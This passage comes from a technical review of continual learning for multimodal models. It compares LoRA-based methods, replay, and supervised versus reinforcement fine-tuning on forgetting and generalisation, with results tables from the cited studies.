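Without stored examples, both simple methods had a higher mean than every dedicated method in the table. With stored examples, SeqFull was practically equal to MR-LoRA, Zhao and colleagues' own method. Li and colleagues claim in their introduction that the simple approach outperforms all the complex methods, which overstates the result with stored examples.

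The three versions of plain LoRA, including IncLoRA, differ by up to 37 points, more than most of the methods differ from one another. IncLoRA used a rank of 8 and a learning rate of 8e-5, while Zhao and colleagues list a rank of 128 and a learning rate of 2e-5 for their own method. If they also used these settings for plain LoRA, IncLoRA had the higher learning rate, so a lower rate cannot explain why it did better. Li and colleagues copied the competing methods' scores instead of tuning and rerunning those methods, so the results don't show whether a well-tuned dedicated method would still add anything.

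Zhao and colleagues' LoRA model also had trouble learning, scoring only 25.6% on science immediately after the science stage, compared with 50.2% when trained on science alone. Its final driving score of 0.8% is probably due largely to badly formed answers. Finance, the last domain, has only multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and after training on it, the model answered a driving question with an option that did not exist.

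MLLM-CL measures how much a model remembers of the five domains, but not whether it keeps the many other abilities it started with. Luo and colleagues check part of this by testing the model on domains it hasn't trained on yet. The original model scored 62.6% on finance. Over the four training stages before finance, its score averaged 50.2% with LoRA and 55.6% with KeepLoRA, so even their best method lost some of an existing ability.

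### Updates in separate directions

The survey *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025) divides methods for multimodal models into those that change the architecture, restrict training, or replay old data. *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023) introduced O-LoRA, a method that restricts training, for text-only models.

O-LoRA adds a new pair of matrices, $B_t$ and $A_t$, for each task $t$ and freezes the pairs from earlier tasks. While the new pair learns, training also minimises a penalty,

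$$\lambda\sum_{i<t}\|B_i^\top B_t\|_F^2,$$

which is zero when every column of $B_t$ is at a right angle to every column of the earlier matrices. For example, if an old module changes the output along the direction (1, 0), a new module that changes it along (0, 1) incurs no penalty. A new module along (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the old one and incurs a penalty of 0.36, before multiplication by $\lambda$.

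*Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) and *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) both give the penalty in this form. Luo and colleagues instead describe it as a constraint on the matrix applied to the input, so that the new module responds to different input features rather than changing the output in different directions. Either way, the number of free directions is limited. In a layer of width 4,096, 32 tasks at rank 128 would use all of them.

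O-LoRA's penalty protects the earlier modules but not the model's original weights. KeepLoRA is designed to protect both. Luo and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ordered by strength, to rebuild a model's attention matrices from only the strongest directions. Accuracy held up well on general datasets but fell sharply on most specialised ones. They concluded that the strongest directions hold general knowledge and that new knowledge should go into the weaker ones.

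KeepLoRA first stores the strongest directions of each original weight matrix as the columns of $W_p$. After every task, it adds the main directions of that task's internal features to another matrix, $M$. When a new task begins, it computes the gradient $G$, which indicates how training would change the weights, and removes the parts that lie in stored directions:

$$\hat{G}=G-W_pW_p^\top G-MM^\top G.$$

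Suppose a new task's gradient is (3, 2, 1), the original model relies on the first direction, and an earlier task relies on the second. KeepLoRA reduces the gradient to (0, 0, 1), leaving only the third direction available. This protects old knowledge but could slow learning if the new task needs the first direction.

KeepLoRA then takes the strongest directions of $\hat{G}$ as the LoRA matrix that reads the input, freezes that matrix, and trains only the other. It adjusts the original weights so that the model's answers are unchanged when training starts. After training, it merges the LoRA module into the model, so answering questions takes no longer than before. *KeepLoRA++* (2026) keeps the two constraints and adds scaling by layer.

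Tests with parts of KeepLoRA removed suggest that protecting earlier tasks matters far more than protecting the original weights. Luo and colleagues taught CLIP eleven classification tasks in sequence. Final accuracy was 75.4% with neither constraint, 76.5% when they protected only the strong directions in the original weights, and 86.1% when they protected only the directions of earlier tasks. Using both constraints also gave 86.1%, and raised accuracy on tasks the model had not yet learned by only 0.9 points. Protecting the strong directions therefore accounts for little of KeepLoRA's advantage in this experiment, though those directions may still hold general knowledge.

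### Answer style and knowledge

*SEFE* (2025) separates two kinds of forgetting that a test score does not distinguish. In superficial forgetting, the model still has the knowledge but answers in the style of a newer task, while in essential forgetting it has lost the knowledge. By this definition, most of LLaVA-OneVision's forgetting after it learned to count was superficial.

The method addresses each kind separately. Answer-style diversification rewrites the training data so that each task calls for several styles of answer. For example, a question about the number of buildings in a satellite image might also appear as a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question. This makes the model less likely to associate a subject with one form of answer. The other part, RegLoRA, adds a penalty during LoRA training to protect weights important to earlier tasks.

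Rewriting the data also improved other methods, including ordinary LoRA and O-LoRA, though SEFE still outperformed them. The gain from rewriting is an imperfect measure of superficial forgetting, because a greater variety of questions may also help a model retain knowledge. *SEFE* itself allows for a slight effect of this kind.

### Separate modules, a router and replay

MR-LoRA trains a separate LoRA module for each domain, starting from the original model each time, and never merges the modules. Later training cannot alter an earlier module, so forgetting can occur only if the system selects the wrong module.

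A router makes this choice. It is another LoRA module, trained on 20 image-and-question pairs from each domain, without the answers. For each new question, the model first runs with the router and receives lettered descriptions of the available experts. It outputs a letter, and the system loads the matching expert to answer the question.

The router chose the expected module for 92–100% of questions, depending on the domain. With only ten pairs per domain, its accuracy on medical questions fell to 69.2%, and the final medical score dropped from 62.7% to 54.3%. The modules can be small, since reducing their rank from 128 to 8 lowered the mean score by only about two points.

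The router's prompt has no option for "none of these", so even a question about a holiday photograph would go to one of the five specialists. MLLM-CL contains no such questions, so it cannot measure how much this harms ordinary use.

Replay can be added to most of these methods. In MLLM-CL, the last stage of training includes at most 80 old examples alongside 60,000 new ones, yet replay raised O-LoRA's mean score from 48.3% to 59.4% and its driving score from 16.9% to 36.5%. So few examples can hardly teach much about driving, and may mainly have restored the way the model answers driving questions. SeqFull, which had forgotten little, gained only 0.3 points. Replay can be impossible where old data are private, as with medical records.

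The table compares the costs of the different methods.

| Method | Extra memory | What it keeps from earlier tasks | Task information needed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention only, or gate and up only | None | Nothing | None |
| SeqFull | None | Nothing | None |
| IncLoRA | One small module, merged after each task | Nothing separate | When each task starts |
| Learning without forgetting | A second copy of the model during training | The previous version of the model | When each task starts |
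| O-LoRA | One small module per task during training | The earlier modules | When each task starts |
| SEFE | A record of the weights to protect | No examples, but the training data must be rewritten | When each task starts |
| KeepLoRA | At most one square matrix of directions per weight matrix | Directions, but no examples | When each task starts |
| MR-LoRA | One module per task and a router | 20 images and questions per task | When each task starts, and a description of it |
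| Replay | Storage for old examples | Images, questions and answers | Which examples to keep from each task |

None of these methods requires a user to label the task when asking a question, but MR-LoRA has to infer the task, which adds an extra run of the model before every answer.

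## Card arithmetic and street navigation with changed rules

Most of the fine-tuning tests so far require only a name, a number or an option letter, which a model can often give in a single step. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used two tasks that take several steps. They trained a model under one set of rules, then changed the rules or the images. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy in every changed version, while further supervised fine-tuning lowered it. Later studies often find the same gap, but several attribute much of it to the length of the supervised training and the data used.

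### The two tasks

In GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and has to write a formula that equals 24, using each card's value exactly once. One version lists the cards as text, and the other shows them in an image. The model's answer must give the cards, the numbers they stand for, and the formula. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the rule test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. The prompt always states the current rule. In the image test the rule stays the same, but a model trained on spades and clubs receives hearts and diamonds.

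In V-IRL, the model follows written directions through a city. At each point it receives four street views, or a text description of nearby landmarks, and chooses to move forward, turn or stop. During training it gives turns as compass directions, such as "northwest". In the rule test it must use relative directions, such as "slightly right". For the image test, the model trains on routes in New York, then follows 18 routes in nine cities.

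Chu and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open multimodal model from Meta. They then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal computation for each.

### One hand under both rules

Suppose the hand is an ace, a 3, a king and a 6. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, give a solution under each rule. When the king counts as 10,

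$$(10 \times 3) - (6 \div 1) = 24.$$

When the king counts as 13, the same steps give $(13 \times 3) - (6 \div 1) = 33$. The model needs a different formula:

$$(6 \times (13 - 1)) \div 3 = 24.$$

A model that has memorised the training procedure may convert the king correctly but repeat the old formula and get 33. Or it may still write 10 for the king, so the arithmetic is correct but uses a number that is not in the hand. In the image version, it can also misread a card before doing any arithmetic.

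The test prompt that Chu and colleagues print contradicts itself. Its rules give the face cards values of 11, 12 and 13, but its description of the answer format still gives them a value of 10. This may be a printing error, since Jin and colleagues show a version of the prompt with a placeholder for the rule in the answer format description. If the model received the prompt as printed, some of its errors came from an ambiguous question.

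### Scores after each kind of training

The table gives percentage scores outside the training distribution. "Before" means after the initial supervised training.

| Task | What changed | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Face-card values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | Face-card values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | Form of directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
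| Navigation, images | Form of directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards, images | Colour of suits | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation, images | City | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The card scores are the share of hands solved within five attempts, and the navigation scores under the new rule are the share of correct steps. In the new cities, the scores match fractions of 18 routes, so the model apparently completed 3 routes before either kind of training, 14 after reinforcement learning and 2 after supervised fine-tuning.

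Chu and colleagues plot the in-distribution scores as curves but don't give the values. Jin and colleagues list in-distribution gains for the same four task versions, in percentage points: 15.3 for text cards, 27.4 for image cards, 15.0 for text navigation and 3.3 for image navigation. They don't name their source, but the out-of-distribution gains they list are identical to the reinforcement learning gains in the table above. If the figures are right, only about a quarter of the gain on text cards and a ninth of the gain on image cards carried over to the new rule.

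Supervised fine-tuning did poorly on cards shown as images, even under the training rule. Chu and colleagues tried ten more runs, varying the learning rate and which parts of the model were frozen, and none exceeded 30% accuracy.

A failure example printed for the image version suggests that text navigation fell from 80.8% to 1.3% because the model kept using the old form of answer, rather than because it completely lost its spatial reasoning. The directions in the example begin "First, turn right to face northwest", and the model answers "northwest" when the new rule requires "right". It picked the correct sentence and direction but used the old form of answer. Because the directions contain both words, following the new rule here takes little spatial reasoning.

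One such habit could produce a score near zero. The printed routes all begin with a turn, and an episode ends when the model runs out of attempts. If the test worked the same way, a model that named every turn by compass direction would fail at the first turn and never reach the steps where it only had to move forward.

Reinforcement learning also left much of the image task unsolved. Under the new rule, the model got 45.0% of steps right, but it completed no more than 1% of the routes after either kind of training. At 45% accuracy per step, a model would finish a ten-step route about three times in 10,000 if its errors were independent.

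### Practice with feedback

The comparison gave reinforcement learning another advantage. During that training, the model could try again after a checking program marked an answer wrong, as it could in the card test. The main supervised runs used only correct first answers.

In a separate experiment on text cards, Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy under the new rule by 0.48 points with one attempt, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. Much of the gain therefore seems to depend on repeated attempts and feedback.

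They also tried supervised fine-tuning on sequences that contained errors and feedback. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, so a lack of practice with feedback can't be the whole explanation. They conclude that memorisation comes from supervised fine-tuning itself rather than its data, which is a broad claim to base on one alternative dataset.

### What happened to visual recognition

Reinforcement learning improved the model's ability to read the cards, while supervised fine-tuning made it worse. Chu and colleagues describe the improvement as a by-product of better generalisation. However, their reward subtracts 1.5 points when the model misreads the cards, so reinforcement learning trained recognition directly. The navigation reward has a similar penalty for missed landmarks.

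Supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to list the cards, because the list is part of the answer it reproduces. Chu and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to the reasoning part of the answer, which contains more tokens, and learns recognition less well. They leave the study of this explanation to later work. All the main runs trained the vision encoder, projector and language model together, so the change in recognition could come from any of them.

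### Why supervised training came first

Every reinforcement learning run on the text cards failed without the initial supervised stage. The original Llama often gave long, unstructured replies. For one hand, it began writing a Python program to search for a solution and ran out of space. The checking program could not extract an answer from these replies, so the model received no useful signal about its arithmetic. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to answer in the required format.

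Too much supervised fine-tuning was also harmful. Reinforcement learning could not restore the lost performance when it started from a navigation model with less than 1% accuracy under the new rule. If a model never produces a correct answer, reinforcement learning has no correct answers to reward.

Whether a model needs supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning depends on the starting model. *Mobile-R1* (2025) cites VisualThinker-R1-Zero, a 2-billion-parameter model that improved at visual reasoning through reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. In *Perception Before Reasoning* (2025), an initial supervised stage lowered accuracy on some question types, and the developers had to add six more categories of data. *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins with supervised fine-tuning, partly to teach the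 model how to revise an answer after visual feedback.

### A peak early in supervised training

Jin and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mostly restores an ability that supervised fine-tuning first improves and then damages. All their experiments are text-only, although their Llama model can accept images. They used the text versions of both tasks and added a third, in which models learned to compute a matrix's rank and then had to compute a determinant.

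Jin and colleagues tested saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout supervised fine-tuning. Early in one run on the card task, accuracy under the new rule rose from zero at checkpoint 10 to 12.4% at checkpoint 50 and 17.5% at checkpoint 140. Badly formatted answers had almost disappeared by checkpoint 50, so they credit the later rise to better arithmetic. In another run, accuracy under the training rule rose from 24.8% to 76.1% between checkpoints 100 and 1,200, while accuracy under the new rule fell from 16.2% to 4.7%, a decline that a developer would miss by testing only on the training rule.

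They then applied reinforcement learning to different checkpoints. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B on text cards, in per cent.

| Supervised checkpoint | Training rule, before | Training rule, after | New rule, before | New rule, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 500 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 | 63.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
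| 1,300 | 60.7 | 57.3 | 18.0 | 8.6 |
| 1,600 | 67.5 | 73.1 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy under the new rule at all eight checkpoints from 400 to 1,100 and lowered it at every other checkpoint tested. The best accuracy after reinforcement learning, 19.7%, only equals the best from supervised fine-tuning alone. This supports the claim of restoration, but each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points because the evaluation set has 234 hands. The best supervised score also tends to be inflated by chance, since it is the highest from many checkpoints.

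Restoring accuracy under the new rule can still be useful if the model keeps the skill it learned in training. After reinforcement learning from checkpoint 800, Qwen solved 47.7% of hands under the training rule, compared with 20.1% at the early peak. But supervised checkpoint 1,300 solved 60.7% under the training rule and 18.0% under the new one without reinforcement learning, so this run doesn't show that reinforcement learning is necessary to combine training-rule skill with new-rule accuracy.

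For Llama, reinforcement learning helped only between about checkpoints 420 and 1,200. Jin and colleagues explain that the model learns by comparing answers with different rewards, so it learns little when nearly all answers fail or nearly all succeed. They estimate that reinforcement learning works best when accuracy on the training rule is 40–80%. The Qwen results don't fit this range well, because reinforcement learning lowered accuracy under the new rule at later checkpoints where accuracy on the training rule was between 61% and 68%.

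Their other explanation is that some hands have several solutions. Supervised fine-tuning penalises a correct equation if it differs from the one in the training data, whereas the reward program accepts any correct equation. This could explain why reinforcement learning makes the model less dependent on one procedure.

Jin and colleagues also used singular value decomposition to compare the weights before and after training. Resetting the strengths of the directions had almost no effect on accuracy, while resetting the directions had a large effect. But the strengths had hardly changed during training, so restoring the old directions restores nearly the entire original matrix. Restoring only some layers is more informative. In Llama, resetting the first ten and last five layers recovered accuracy under the new rule.

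The text-only experiments don't test whether Chu and colleagues' large gains on red cards and new cities also came from recovering lost accuracy. Showing this would require a record of visual accuracy throughout the initial supervised stage.

### Later tests on visual tasks

Some later results on images are consistent with those of Chu and colleagues. According to *Mobile-R1*, the R1-V project found that reinforcement learning did well out of distribution, while supervised fine-tuning excelled on the training domain. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) compared the two methods using the same starting model and data, and found that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards steadily improved visual reasoning on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

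The advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning can depend on what changes. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) tested models that control robots from images and instructions. Reinforcement learning did about as well as supervised fine-tuning when the visual conditions changed, better with unfamiliar objects, and much better when the robot had to carry out movements under new conditions. In the new-city test, by contrast, the largest gain came when the images changed.

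Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, instead changed the supervised data. If every training prompt contains the same rule, a model can ignore the rule without losing accuracy. Varying the prompts removed this shortcut and helped models follow new instructions. Adding chains of thought helped them solve harder problems, such as five-card hands. Combining the two changes matched or exceeded the performance of reinforcement learning, which contradicts the view that supervised fine-tuning inevitably leads to memorisation.

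Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, offer another explanation based on data, with experiments on image classification and on locating described objects. They had Qwen2.5-VL answer each training question eight times. A question was easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. Their form of reinforcement learning, GRPO, weights answer $k$ by

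$$A^k = \frac{r^k-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)+\delta},$$

where $r^k$ is its reward and $\delta$ is a small constant. If all eight rewards are equal, every $A^k$ is zero, so easy and hard questions contribute almost nothing to training. Supervised fine-tuning learns from all of them.

To test the effect, Lu and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on equal-sized sets of easy, medium and hard images from 100 ImageNet classes. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model. ImageNet-R contains artistic versions of the objects, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

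| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +1.0 | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Medium | +7.3 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Hard | +7.1 | −14.1 | −6.2 |

Training on hard images improved the model's performance on the original task as much as training on medium ones did, but greatly reduced its accuracy on the artistic versions. Some of the hard images may have been mislabelled, since Kisel and colleagues found errors in ImageNet. Hard examples had a much weaker effect when the same model was trained to locate objects, changing its out-of-distribution scores by less than a point. Lu and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning without the hard examples generalised better than reinforcement learning, including on more complex reasoning tasks.

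The amount of data matters too, at least in text. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem did worse than reinforcement learning, which had used eight sampled answers per problem. When supervised fine-tuning used the same total number of answers, about 138,000, it did about as well. It did better still when 90% of the answers came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. Because that mix depends on a model trained by reinforcement learning, the result doesn't show that developers could do without reinforcement learning.

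## Whether reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

Chu and colleagues measured how well a new skill carried over to changed rules. Other researchers have compared how reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning affect abilities the model already had. Several found that reinforcement learning damages them much less. However, two of the main studies on multimodal models used a learning rate ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning, which can cause forgetting by itself. In July 2026, a test on newer tasks found severe forgetting with reinforcement learning too.

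### GRPO and GSPO

Most of these studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The model samples $G$ answers to each question, and answer $i$ gets an advantage $A_i$, its reward relative to the rest of the group. If two of eight answers earn 1 and the others earn 0, the correct ones have an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Apart from a clipping rule that limits large updates, training maximises the average of

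$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_t\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,A_i-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

$L_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the current model, $\pi_\theta$, divided by the probability under the version that generated the answer. Raising the first term makes the tokens of good answers more likely and those of bad answers less likely. The second term, the KL term, penalises distance from a reference model, usually the one that training started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A later variant, GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios, and leaves out the KL term.

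### Jigsaw puzzles and a sequence of seven tasks

In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) chose a task that their models could not do, which was to put nine shuffled pieces of a COCO photograph in the correct order. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL solved none of the 100 test puzzles at any size they tried, and GPT-4o also solved none. After 27,360 steps of GRPO, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 66% and the 7-billion-parameter model solved 75%.

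They also ran supervised fine-tuning on three kinds of answer. The first gave only the correct order. The second added reasoning from GPT-4o, which was given both the puzzle and its solution. The third consisted of correct answers, with reasoning, from the model they had already trained with GRPO. The table shows percentage scores for the 7-billion-parameter model. RefCOCO tests whether a model can locate a described object, and DocVQA tests whether it can answer questions about scanned documents.

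| Test | Original | GRPO | Supervised, order only | Supervised, GPT-4o's reasoning | Supervised, GRPO model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzles | 0.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 |
| RefCOCO | 90.0 | 89.4 | 32.9 | 52.5 | 81.4 |
| DocVQA | 94.4 | 94.4 | 67.1 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| MMStar (general questions) | 62.8 | 64.4 | 0.0 | 59.1 | 60.4 |
| POPE | 86.2 | 86.0 | 16.3 | 74.1 | 83.1 |
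| MMMU | 51.3 | 50.0 | 22.4 | 46.1 | 48.8 |

GRPO left the old abilities almost intact, while only 400 steps of training on bare orders damaged them severely. Much of the damage was to the format of the answers. MMStar is multiple choice and guessing would score about 25%, so a score of zero means the model no longer gave usable answers. When asked to locate an object, the model often returned a plain list of numbers, as in the puzzles, instead of labelled coordinates.

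Lai, Zhao and colleagues tested a longer sequence in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on seven datasets in turn, using supervised fine-tuning for one model and GRPO for another. The sequence started with science questions and included geometry and pathology. By the end, the supervised model had fallen an average of 10.4 points below its best score on each task, and the GRPO model had fallen 2.3 points. On the science questions, the supervised model fell from 95.2% to 76.1% and the GRPO model from 95.6% to 93.0%.

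GRPO sometimes learned less than supervised fine-tuning, ending at 41.3% on pathology against 62.2%. In geometry, some of the supervised model's loss probably came from learning to answer without working the problem out, rather than from forgetting. The original model scored 37.7% and the supervised one ended at 20.2%, but a supervised model trained on all seven tasks together scored only 18.1%, so later tasks cannot explain the loss. GRPO without a chain of thought also did badly, ending at 23.8%.

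Lai and colleagues ran each of their general tests with and without a chain of thought, which gives a closer look at reasoning. RLOO and ReMax are reinforcement learning methods that differ from GRPO mainly in what they compare each answer's reward with. RLOO uses the average reward of the other sampled answers, and ReMax uses the reward of the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token.

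| Training | MMMU, reasoning first | MMMU, direct answer | MMLU-Pro, reasoning first | MMLU-Pro, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 48.7 | 47.5 | 40.0 |
| Supervised | 40.1 | 39.9 | 30.6 | 30.1 |
| GRPO | 54.2 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 42.2 |
| RLOO | 53.7 | 46.8 | 45.1 | 39.7 |
| ReMax | 48.7 | 51.6 | 35.4 | 41.0 |

Reasoning before answering raised the model's MMLU-Pro score by 7.5 points before training. After supervised fine-tuning, it added almost nothing, and direct answers were also worse. After reinforcement learning with ReMax, direct answers were as good as before training, but reasoning before answering lowered the score by 5.6 points. The ReMax model had kept the knowledge these questions require but no longer benefited from written reasoning, so reinforcement learning does not always protect reasoning.

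Both studies used a learning rate of 1e-6 for reinforcement learning and 1e-5 for supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues had found that, in supervised fine-tuning, this difference alone could determine whether a Qwen model lost 34 points or less than two on new questions about new images. The two studies therefore show that typical reinforcement learning runs forget less than typical supervised ones, but not how much of the gap would remain at equal learning rates.

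### Closeness to the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could reach between learning a new task and keeping old abilities. They taught a text-only Qwen model mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning kept more of the old abilities. None of these tasks involved answering questions about images.

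They propose that forgetting depends on how far the model's output has moved on the new task,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one. A developer can measure this without any data from the old tasks.

To test the idea thoroughly, the researchers built a small experiment in which a network learns to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. It answers with a digit, and any even digit counts as correct for an even image. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising clothes, then on the digit task alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothes.

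Suppose that any even digit counts as a correct answer for an image of a 4, and that the original network gives "4" a probability of 0.60, "8" 0.16, "0" 0.04, and the odd digits 0.20 in total. Removing the odd digits and rescaling gives 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. This distribution $q$ is always correct, and its divergence from the original, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|\pi_0)$, is $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$. A network trained on data that label every even digit "0" would also always be correct, but its divergence would be $-\log 0.04 \approx 3.2$. Reinforcement learning can settle near $q$ because it rewards any even digit, whereas supervised fine-tuning fits the network to its labels even when they are far from the original distribution.

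In this experiment, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both kinds of training, compared with 71% in the text models. Shenfeld and colleagues also computed the correct labels closest to the original network's output. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting therefore depended less on the training method than on the answers the network learned to give.

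They prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the correct solution closest to the starting model. Large neural networks may not meet these conditions. The proof also measures closeness by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, the reverse of the divergence that best predicted forgetting, though in the digit experiment this reverse divergence predicted forgetting nearly as well, accounting for 93% of the variation.

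In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only Qwen model on science questions by supervised fine-tuning, then continued with reinforcement learning. The final model kept more of its earlier abilities than the supervised one, even though its output had moved further from the original model's. This does not fit Shenfeld and colleagues' account, but it does not directly contradict it, because the divergence was measured on old tasks instead of the new one. The result shows that a model's output can change considerably while it still gets old questions right.

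Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest looking inside the model instead. They identified the attention heads (separate units within self-attention) that the original model relied on for the science questions. After reinforcement learning, the model still used about 68% of them, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning alone. This is one comparison in one 3-billion-parameter model, and it does not show that continuing to use those heads preserved the other abilities.

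### Training on the model's own outputs

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) argues for another explanation, that reinforcement learning forgets less because the model learns from answers it wrote itself. Lai and colleagues summarise this explanation as the "mode-seeking" nature of such data, meaning that training concentrates probability on answers that were already likely under the model instead of spreading it over everything in an outside dataset.

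The two explanations largely agree, since training a model on its own answers tends to keep it close to the original. Shenfeld and colleagues found support for both on the science questions. A method that samples the model's own answers and trains only on the correct ones caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Another method, SimPO, trains the model against wrong answers but takes all its examples from outside the model, and it caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Forgetting therefore depended more on where the answers came from than on whether the model also learned from wrong ones.

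Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation on images, with results in the last column of their jigsaw table. Supervised training on the GRPO model's reasoning instead of GPT-4o's reduced the drop in the RefCOCO score from 37.5 points to 8.6 and the drop in the POPE score from 12.1 to 3.1. All three supervised runs used the same learning rate, so it can't account for the differences between them. GRPO lost less than a point on each test, and its lower learning rate may explain some of the remaining gap.

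In a text-only version of the experiment with mathematics problems, supervised fine-tuning on the GRPO model's reasoning reduced instruction following only slightly more than GRPO did. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 80.6% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, before training. It scored 64.4% after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's reasoning, 80.0% after fine-tuning on the GRPO model's reasoning, and 80.5% after GRPO.

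Zhang and colleagues then stopped GRPO after 5,472 steps, when the model still solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles. They took its reasoning, attached the correct answers, and trained the original model on the result. That model learned the puzzles and kept its old abilities about as well as before. Most of the reasoning it was trained on must have led to a different answer from the one attached, so the familiar wording apparently protected the old abilities. A developer who used this method would teach the model to write reasoning that does not lead to its answers.

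They measured familiarity by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. If every token in a text has a probability of one half, the text has a perplexity of 2. Under the original model, GPT-4o's reasoning had a higher perplexity than the GRPO model's reasoning.

To explain why familiar text does less harm, they consider one small training step. If the model trains on text $u$ with learning rate $\eta$, the log probability of another text $v$ changes by about

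$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v).$$

Swapping $u$ and $v$ gives the same number. Zhang and colleagues reason that earlier training on $v$ made the model's own style of reasoning, $u$, more likely, so training on $u$ should now make $v$ more likely. The symmetry holds for a single step from the same weights. Extending it to all of pre-training assumes the relation between the two gradients stayed roughly constant. A text can also be likely for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

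Lai and colleagues favour another explanation, similar to the one Lu and colleagues gave for generalisation, in which GRPO makes no update on questions far beyond the model's ability, so those questions do not disturb it. To save computation, Lai and colleagues tried removing such questions before training. This discarded about half the data, but average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Questions that were too hard at the start may have become useful later, so a single test before training is a poor way to decide which to drop.

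### Five newer reasoning tasks

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies understate forgetting. Lai and colleagues used datasets from 2018 to 2023, which may have been in the training data for Qwen2.5-VL, released in 2025. Zhang and colleagues trained their multimodal models on only one task. Luo and colleagues therefore built MRCL (Multimodal Reasoning Continual Learning) from datasets released in 2025 or later. Models learn its tasks in the order shown.

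| Task | Release | Training examples | Test examples | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedBookVQA | June 2025 | 1,400 | 600 | Recognises symptoms and surgical procedures |
| Navigation | October 2025 | 1,500 | 500 | Gives the shortest path across a grid with holes |
| We-Math2.0 | August 2025 | 5,700 | 3,700 | Solves mathematics problems, many with geometric figures |
| Puzzle | October 2025 | 6,000 | 400 | Picks the right arrangement of a picture cut into four |
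| FinMME | May 2025 | 8,000 | 1,000 | Answers questions about financial charts |

They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-VL's technical report dates from November 2025, after all five releases, which makes overlap with its training data less likely but still possible.

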